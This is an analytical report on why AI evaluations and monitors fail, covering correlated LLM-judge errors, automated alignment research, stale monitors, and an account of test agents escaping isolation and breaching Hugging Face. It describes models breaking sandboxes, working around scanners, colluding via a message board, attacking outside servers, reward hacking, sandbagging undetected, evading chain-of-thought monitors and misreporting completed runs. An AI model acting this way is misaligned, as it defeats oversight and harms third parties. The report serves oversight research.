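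Existing tools would normally repair or discard even the few tests that revealed a fault, because those tests fail on the code that the model was given. The researchers kept them only for the experiment. Accepting only passing tests makes some sense for detecting later changes in the software's behaviour, but a tool that does this cannot report a bug that is already there, so it is blind to such bugs in Rae and Alexander's sense.

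Charoosaei and colleagues followed the bad tests through later changes to the software, and 83% to 91% of them still required the faulty behavior in order to pass at the end. The projects' own tests caught 36% of these faults at some point in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

These percentages would probably be lower for a careful team with a stronger model. The faults were artificial, and the experiment simulated a developer who accepts every test without reading it. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found the same general tendency in code from 24 Java projects, where AI-written tests mainly captured what a program did rather than what it should do. They still had more potential to find faults than tests from EvoSuite, an older automatic tool, so a team that would otherwise use EvoSuite may gain from switching to AI-written tests.

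An obvious remedy is to show the model the requirement and hide the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this with five models and ten real bugs, and the models' expected values matched the requirements better than they matched the code. Ten bugs is a very small sample. The researchers also wrote each requirement by comparing the buggy code with the corrected code, so it described exactly the behaviour in question, and everyday requirements are vaguer. Still, an evaluation team can usually write down how its scoring should work, even though nobody can list everything a model might be able to do.

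### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one AI model, called a judge, to grade another's answers, because people cannot read them all. As a precaution, they can add a second judge from another company. If each judge misses 20% of problems and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if they miss exactly the same problems, together they still miss 20%, and the second judge raises confidence without catching any more problems.

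Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often several hundred models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

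Some of this overlap may be harmless. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and a mistake in the answer key would make every good model look wrong in the same way.

Kim and colleagues also used a model's own answers as the key for grading other models. The judge scored weaker models too high, because it marked errors it shared with them as correct. It scored stronger models too low, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. The second effect is more worrying for a capability evaluation, because an older model grading a more capable new one may mark correct work as failure and so support ruling out a capability when the evidence doesn't justify it.

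Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that they think alike. The basic calculation is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

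If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the models' real accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). They also compared 130 models and found that more able models made more similar mistakes. They note that these are correlations, and that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to a judge without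 making it less able.

### What a panel of judges is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for such independent judges.

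A standard formula converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/r, or 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, but Kohli found that difficult items explained only a small part of the shortfall.

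The strongest models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was only 71%, and their majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 68%.

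Wrong reference answers could explain part of the high correlation, since every accurate judge would be marked wrong on the same items. Using a different kind of judge may not avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors with "decision models", a separate class of AI judge, although it tested only two of them.

For two checkers that each miss a share m of problems, the share that both miss is:

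m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The table applies this to two checkers that each miss 20%.

| Correlation between their misses | Problems both miss |
|---|---|
| 0, independent errors | 4% |
| 0.21, as Hossain and colleagues found among ten judges built on smaller open models | 7% |
| 0.39, as Kohli found among nine models | 10% |
| 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models | 13% |
| 1, identical errors | 20% |

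The three middle correlations come from tasks other than finding safety problems, so these rows are only illustrative. A second checker is still worth having, since at a correlation of 0.56 it reduces the share of problems missed from 20% to 13%. The false assurance comes from assuming that the checkers err independently, which would lead a team to expect to miss 4% of problems when it would miss more than three times as many.

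Choosing judges only for their independence doesn't solve this. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, and the panel was worth 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. But on the 400 general pairs, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the smaller panel. On the safety pairs, the larger panel did better than the smaller one, at 71%.

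### Safety arguments

Researchers have used language models both to draft safety cases and to look for defeaters in cases written by people. *SmartGSN* (2024), a paper on a tool for managing safety cases, mentions earlier work in which GPT-4 generated safety cases automatically. *CoDefeater* (2024) used language models to find defeaters and called the results promising, with a human analyst still involved throughout.

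Establishing what the models missed or invented is harder, because experts do not agree well on what makes a good defeater. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts reviewed AI-written defeaters by hand and showed low agreement on their quality. One of the safety cases concerned adaptive cruise control, which is much better understood than an advanced AI model. Without an agreed list of real defeaters, nobody can count how many a model overlooked. The paper proposes rating defeaters with an automatic text classifier. If it is trained on expert ratings, its ratings will reflect the experts' disagreement but look more objective.

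*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that safety teams are inconsistent in how they document defeaters (objections that could undermine a safety case), which allows a team to game an audit and project false confidence. It recommends recording who or what raised each defeater, why the team dismissed it and what risk remains. Such a record seems especially useful when a model raised the defeaters, because a model can list fifty objections in a minute, and a safety case that answers all fifty will look thorough even if the most important objection is missing.

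Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues extend the worry to safety research as a whole in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, because much of the research consists of "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard for people to check. They did not test this in an experiment, but the measured overlap in models' mistakes makes it more plausible, since a second AI reviewer may accept the first one's error.

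### Petri, Bloom and Anthropic's automated researchers

AI checkers also have advantages, such as being able to try far more situations than people could write by hand. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI agents to create simulated situations and test how another model behaves in them over several turns. Bloom, released two months later, generates a set of evaluations for whatever behaviour the user wants to measure, and needs no labelled answers. Anthropic also reports that its auditing agents uncovered hidden goals in tests on known dangers, and it has published AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours.

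In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to find several kinds of misbehaviour in models from different companies. They read transcripts themselves, then had GPT-5.5 sort 20 runs per model to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Their margins of error do not cover mistakes by GPT-5.5. They also warn that a low rate may only mean they had not found the situation most likely to make the model misbehave. In one set of simulations, models deliberately gave monitoring transcripts false labels to influence what happened next, so an AI judge's errors may not always be accidental.

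The most favourable evidence is an Anthropic study from August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
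- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

Five AI agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. A method that raised the score from 40% to 88%, for example, would have closed 80% of the gap. The researchers rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

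The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Results in Petri improved in almost every comparison, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents had done more than learn to pass particular tests.

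The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic also reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

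The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was Opus 4.8, like the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic thinks the monitor probably caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but says later models may not.

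In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Petri was an independent test in the main experiment but not in this trial, because Sonnet 5 was directly improving the early version's Petri score.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the study's main limits. It covered only failures that people already know how to measure, and a rare or new failure may have no benchmark. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also chose problems with scores, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automation is more dangerous where people have to judge the results. People have to judge safety cases, so success on these ten problems is little evidence of how well AI can write them.

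### The review that people still have to do

Someone who knows what the software is for should check each expected value in AI-written tests against the requirement. That person should also review the failing tests that the tool would otherwise discard, since some of them reveal real faults. Neither check looks urgent when all the tests shown have passed, so a team with a deadline will be tempted to skip both.

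Long research runs are harder to review. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that each of three runs at Arcadia Impact produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon, and that researchers who read through them often formed wrong impressions. A hurried reader would presumably do worse. Specific questions can help. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of an experiment and reported that the run had completed successfully, but it admitted the change when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved files. Asking such a question takes a minute, although it works only if the model answers honestly.

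People need to label a sample of cases themselves to find out how much an AI judge misses. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set, and used 100 examples in some of their tests. For rare harms, a random sample has to be far larger. If one transcript in a hundred is harmful, 100 transcripts will contain about one harmful case. Estimating a miss rate of 20% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 harmful cases, or about 6,000 transcripts. Reading them at three minutes each would take one person 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Planting 60 known harmful cases would be much quicker, but it would test the judge only on harms that somebody had already thought of.

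At least two experts need to read a safety argument separately, because experts agreed so little about defeaters for a car's cruise control. They also need time to work out why they disagree. A team close to its launch date may ask only one expert and so miss any disagreement.

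## Checks built for earlier models: OpenAI's long-horizon model and GPT-6 Astra

If a team reuses its monitor's measured miss rate for a new model, the figure may be wrong even though the monitor has not changed, because the new model may misbehave in ways that the old one never did. OpenAI had this problem in 2026 with a model that could work unattended for very long periods, and again with its flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

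### The long-horizon model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model did things that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

OpenAI does not list those evaluations, but it says tests intended for shorter work may miss what a model does over longer periods. Controls on AI assistants often have a similar limit because they judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Neither rule deals with a series of permitted actions that adds up to something the user would have refused.

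In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was being tested, should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the technique and used it in their own record attempts.

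In a test that stopped after 30 minutes, the model would have stayed in its sandbox. Longer runs carry more risk even if a model is no more likely to misbehave at any given step. If it has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting something unwanted at each step, the chance of seeing at least one attempt is about 5% in a 50-step test (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) but over 99% in a 5,000-step job. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so the chance per step may rise too.

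In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. When a scanner blocked it, the model deliberately worked around the scanner. It explained this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so someone reading the whole record would have noticed.

OpenAI mentions no deadline, so haste is not documented here. As well as running evaluations, the company restricted access to the model and monitored its behaviour, and so discovered the gap before any customer had the model.

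### The new safeguards and the replay

OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that reads the model's full sequence of actions, called its trajectory. If the model seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

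Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low-severity. In one miss, the model connected to other machines under its user's name and tried to reach colleagues' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end. The low rating was partly due to luck, because the command timed out.

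OpenAI was right to run this trial, but it does not report how many situations it replayed or what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught. The situations came from misbehaviour that somebody had already noticed, so easily noticed kinds were probably overrepresented. The model also did not always repeat its earlier actions, and when it behaved well in a replay, there was no misbehaviour for the monitor to catch.

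When OpenAI published its post in July, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. Nobody had selected the cases from those weeks in advance, which makes them better evidence in one respect. But the strength of that evidence depends on the monitor's recall, and it doesn't cover unmonitored work, such as the evaluations where the Hugging Face breach began that month.

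### Why a validation expires

Suppose a developer has 50 transcripts in which an old model did something harmful, and its monitor flags all 50. The formula for a run of failures also works for a run of catches, and gives the lowest recall compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.94

The monitor therefore has a recall of at least 94% on such transcripts, assuming that the 50 are a random sample of the transcripts it will have to classify. A new model's transcripts come from a different population, so the test gives no lower limit on the monitor's recall for them. A safety case that quotes the 94% for the new model has no evidence for that step.

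A monitor's recall can fall when the model it watches changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of harmful transcripts in which the model writes down its intention, and 60% of those in which only the model's actions reveal it. If the old model wrote down its intention in 95% of harmful transcripts, overall recall was about 96% (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%). If the new model does so in half of them, recall drops to 79%.

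A monitor's accuracy also depends on how capable it is compared with the agent. METR (2026) found this in experiments where one model watched for an agent working on a second task alongside its assigned one. A monitor built on last year's model will presumably become less accurate each time the agents improve.

### GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning

Developers rely heavily on monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI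 pushed the model to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got through sabotage tasks undetected. The company found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

A monitor also cannot read reasoning that the model never writes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, estimates that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra did so well on the test. The same team had used data up to April 2026 to forecast a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

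Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI disclosed this weakness at launch. It points out that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. It extended its misalignment monitoring to all the work Astra does with tools for outside customers, and concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely solely on its chain of thought.

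However, the lower monitorability makes one of OpenAI's other figures harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Leaving false alarms aside, this could mean that Astra misbehaved about half as often, or that it misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor's recall was about half as high. METR had raised this worry in June, after testing Sol.

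Even so, Astra is probably better behaved than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation, based on the Hugging Face breach, that tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Testers can see whether a model attacked the wrong target whatever it wrote in its reasoning, so this result should depend less on monitorability. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because the evaluation covers a failure that OpenAI already knew about and the company does not give the number of runs.

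Astra's ability to underperform unnoticed also matters for capability tests. A review of its reasoning, like METR's review of GPT-5's, would be weaker evidence that the model was not holding back. This affects any area in which a developer wants to rule out an ability. It hardly affects Astra's rating for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had already placed it at "Critical", the level above "High".

### Tests that models have outgrown

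Capability tests become outdated more visibly than monitors do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the Cybench hacking puzzles when it had 30 tries at each, according to AI World, which quotes Anthropic as saying the set was "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". *Section 3*, notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores for first attempts on 35 of the puzzles. Opus 4.5 solved 89%, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved 100%. Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 widely but limited Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders, and nobody could tell why from these scores.

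Testers can at least tell from a perfect score that they need a harder test, and nobody could use that score to rule out an ability. They get no such warning when a model has outgrown a monitor.

Saturated tests, on which models score close to the maximum, can still mislead people who compare models. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, although Mythos was much better at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version from April, so the early results no longer applied, even though the model's name was the same.

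METR's time horizons have a ceiling too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has few tasks that long. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures and reads off where it crosses 50%. In simplified form, if a model succeeds at a share P of tasks that take a person t hours, its time horizon h is:

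h = t × (P / (1 − P))^(1/b)

Here b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 1 and the suite has five tasks of 16 hours. A model that solves three of them has a time horizon of 24 hours (16 × 0.6 / 0.4). If it solves four, the estimate jumps to 64 hours, and if it solves all five, the formula gives no finite answer. METR's real curve uses all the tasks, which makes the estimate somewhat steadier, but the shorter tasks add little information about a model that solves nearly all of them.

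Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that for the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the interval was too wide to tell whether progress had accelerated. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

Cheating made the shortage of long tasks worse for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of METR's three estimates for the model are above the 16-hour limit. METR got the middle estimate, 71 hours, by excluding attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several informative long tasks.

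Even below the ceiling, equal ratios between time horizons need not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. A tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as test suites add longer tasks.

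On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage by The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the length of the tasks models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal gives, it will grow about tenfold in a year, so models may soon outgrow the new suite too.

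### Reusing a check and revalidating it

There are good reasons to reuse an old check, most obviously that it saves time and money. Running METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite takes about 1,000 attempts, six for each task. In theory they could finish in a day, but METR says the process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspected cheating. A new suite costs more, since METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks to learn how long they take. AI models cannot yet take over the design work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. METR does, however, rate the newest models' work as "borderline above the bar".

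Reusing checks also keeps results comparable. When METR (2026) moved to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January, it did not rerun the models from before 2023, so it could not directly compare the old and new growth rates over the whole period. It had to join its old estimates for those models to the new estimates for later ones.

Users of an old check have also already found many of its bugs and know how earlier models scored, while a new check may have faults that nobody has found yet. Old checks can still expose old problems. For example, OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on Astra to make sure that they no longer worked. Passing an old safety test becomes weaker evidence of safety as the test ages, but the developer still learns something useful if a new model fails it.

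A developer can therefore keep the old monitor and check that it works on the new model. The check needs perhaps 20 harmful transcripts from the new model, which take an hour to read at three minutes each. The developer can get them by instructing the model to carry out harmful tasks in a simulation, or by putting it back into the situations of past incidents. If recall has fallen from 94% to 70%, the monitor will miss about six of the 20. It might miss one or two even at 94%, so the developer should decide in advance how many misses are too many. If four or more misses count as a failure, the check would detect the drop about 89% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time.

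Such a small trial can reveal a large drop in recall, but it cannot establish that recall is still high. Catching all 20 would only support a claim of at least 86% recall, and the team would need to catch 59 out of 59 to claim at least 95%. The team should report the results from the two sources of transcripts separately because the sources have different weaknesses. A model told to misbehave may be easier or harder to catch than one that misbehaves on its own, and past incidents include only failures that somebody has already noticed.

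For a capability test, the equivalent is to run the best existing model first. If that model solves nearly every task, the test cannot measure how much better the new model is, and the team needs harder tasks before testing the new model.

A developer would have to repeat these checks whenever the model, its scaffold or the length of its jobs changes. By November 2026, OpenAI was already on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong (2026) tested on Epoch AI's own office work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A validation done at GPT-6 Astra's launch in September would have been out of date in less than three months.

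## The Hugging Face breach: warnings that did not stop an evaluation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the hosting company Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for about six weeks. An internal team had noticed agents on the internet in late May, and a security tool had raised an alert in June. Just before restarting the evaluation, OpenAI had repaired a server that agents had taken over.

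Outsiders know about these warnings mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. METR and Redwood Research also investigated and published their results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But the scope that OpenAI and METR agreed on began on 26 June and left out the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation, so METR did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings.

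### Three warnings before the attack

Agents in training and testing often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared package server. OpenAI meant most of them to work separately, but on 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and began to reply. By 26 May, some agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told.

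On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. But the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. They apparently missed the administrator access, which responders found only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the server.

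OpenAI then took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and started a rebuilt version. The rebuild also wiped the message board. According to METR, OpenAI approved restarting its experiments on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

### The attack and its discovery

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used a new message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were running an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

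These figures depend partly on AI analysis. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading. METR found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR warns that its account of the agents' deception may therefore be too charitable.

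The attack weakened considerably early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its security team, working with its own AI agents, had detected the attack without help from OpenAI.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own models were responsible. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual use of credentials in its research systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced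 two of these credentials and that it had found one of OpenAI's server names during its investigation.

OpenAI was partly lucky to make this connection when it did. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had the server name, though, so it might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI anyway.

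### What OpenAI knew about its safeguards

| Safeguard | What OpenAI expected of it | Testing reported from before the breach | Where the information stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | It would keep agents off the internet and, in most runs, apart from one another | OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but gives no details | A team saw it fail in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance |
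| Security alerts | They would reveal suspicious activity | None | Alerts reached responders on 27 June and 5 July, but OpenAI lists none during the attack |
| On-call review | Staff would decide whether a run had to stop | None | On-call staff saw the message board on 27 June and let the run continue |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | It would flag misbehaviour in many training runs and most internal coding work | None for these evaluations | The monitors did not run on these evaluations, so they produced no information |

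The claim of testing comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report. OpenAI does not describe the tests, but a small one could easily have missed the danger. If one agent in 10,000 could find a way out by itself, a trial with 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents after the restart. With 20,000, the chance would be about 86%. Once the agents had a message board, a single escape could also help all the others.

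By July OpenAI also had direct evidence that its isolation could fail, because the agents had already broken it in May. The repair fixed the weaknesses that responders had found, but the agents then used a different one. OpenAI does not say whether anyone tested the rebuilt server by attacking it before the evaluations restarted. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) still described its test environment as "highly isolated".

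### Why the product guardrails were absent

OpenAI reports that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour. It had turned some of them off because ExploitGym is meant to measure the most a model can do, and refusals or blocked attempts would hide the model's ability. OpenAI relied on isolation instead to keep the tests safe.

This is a good reason to remove safeguards that block the assigned work, but not ones that only monitor. The product guardrails fall into three groups of differing relevance.

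OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers block dangerous hacking requests from customers. OpenAI says the classifiers would have flagged the responses in ExploitGym as unsafe, which is unsurprising because ExploitGym's tasks require hacking. If a classifier flags both the assigned task and the escape, responders cannot use its flags to identify which agents have left the test.

Instructions and surrounding software also make OpenAI's products less likely to misbehave. In preliminary experiments after the breach, the product versions of the models were less than a hundredth as likely to compromise infrastructure outside the test. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents might never have built up a large message board, but in July a single agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

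The most relevant guardrail is "auto-review", in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Such a reviewer could allow attacks on the agent's assigned target and still flag attacks on anyone else. The monitors that read agents' reasoning could also have raised alarms without lowering any score. OpenAI was already using them on other work but had not extended them to these evaluations.

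OpenAI replayed the incident with monitors from after the event, and the results suggested that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. By then, OpenAI had improved the monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour in this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of what the early July monitors would have caught.

### Silent failures and misread warnings

Some of OpenAI's checks failed without any sign. The isolation failed again on 8 July, and OpenAI lists no alert about it. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had a similar weakness, because it checked whether an agent submitted the right answer but not how the agent had obtained it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce right answers without doing the hacking. They could have received full marks for these answers but did not know it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging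 Face mainly to learn how to fool a stricter check that OpenAI was not using.

This fault would have made a model look more capable than it was, so it would not have led to a false rule-out. Training had a more dangerous version of the same fault. When OpenAI reviewed old transcripts, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score from the automatic grader.

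OpenAI says its reasoning monitors covered many training runs at the time, but does not say whether they covered this one. If they did, they either missed the behaviour or raised flags that nobody acted on. If they did not, this was another gap in coverage.

The failures after the late-May observation and the June alert were of a different kind, because people had the information. On 27 June responders knew that agents in an evaluation were communicating through an improvised channel and moving around the network. This comes close to what Rae and Alexander call "neither blind nor safe". The alarm had worked, so a more sensitive one would have made no difference. The on-call staff needed a rule about what to do next.

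OpenAI does not explain their decision. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym tells models to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working normally. That could excuse some of the scanning, but agents that were meant to be isolated had no reason to exchange messages.

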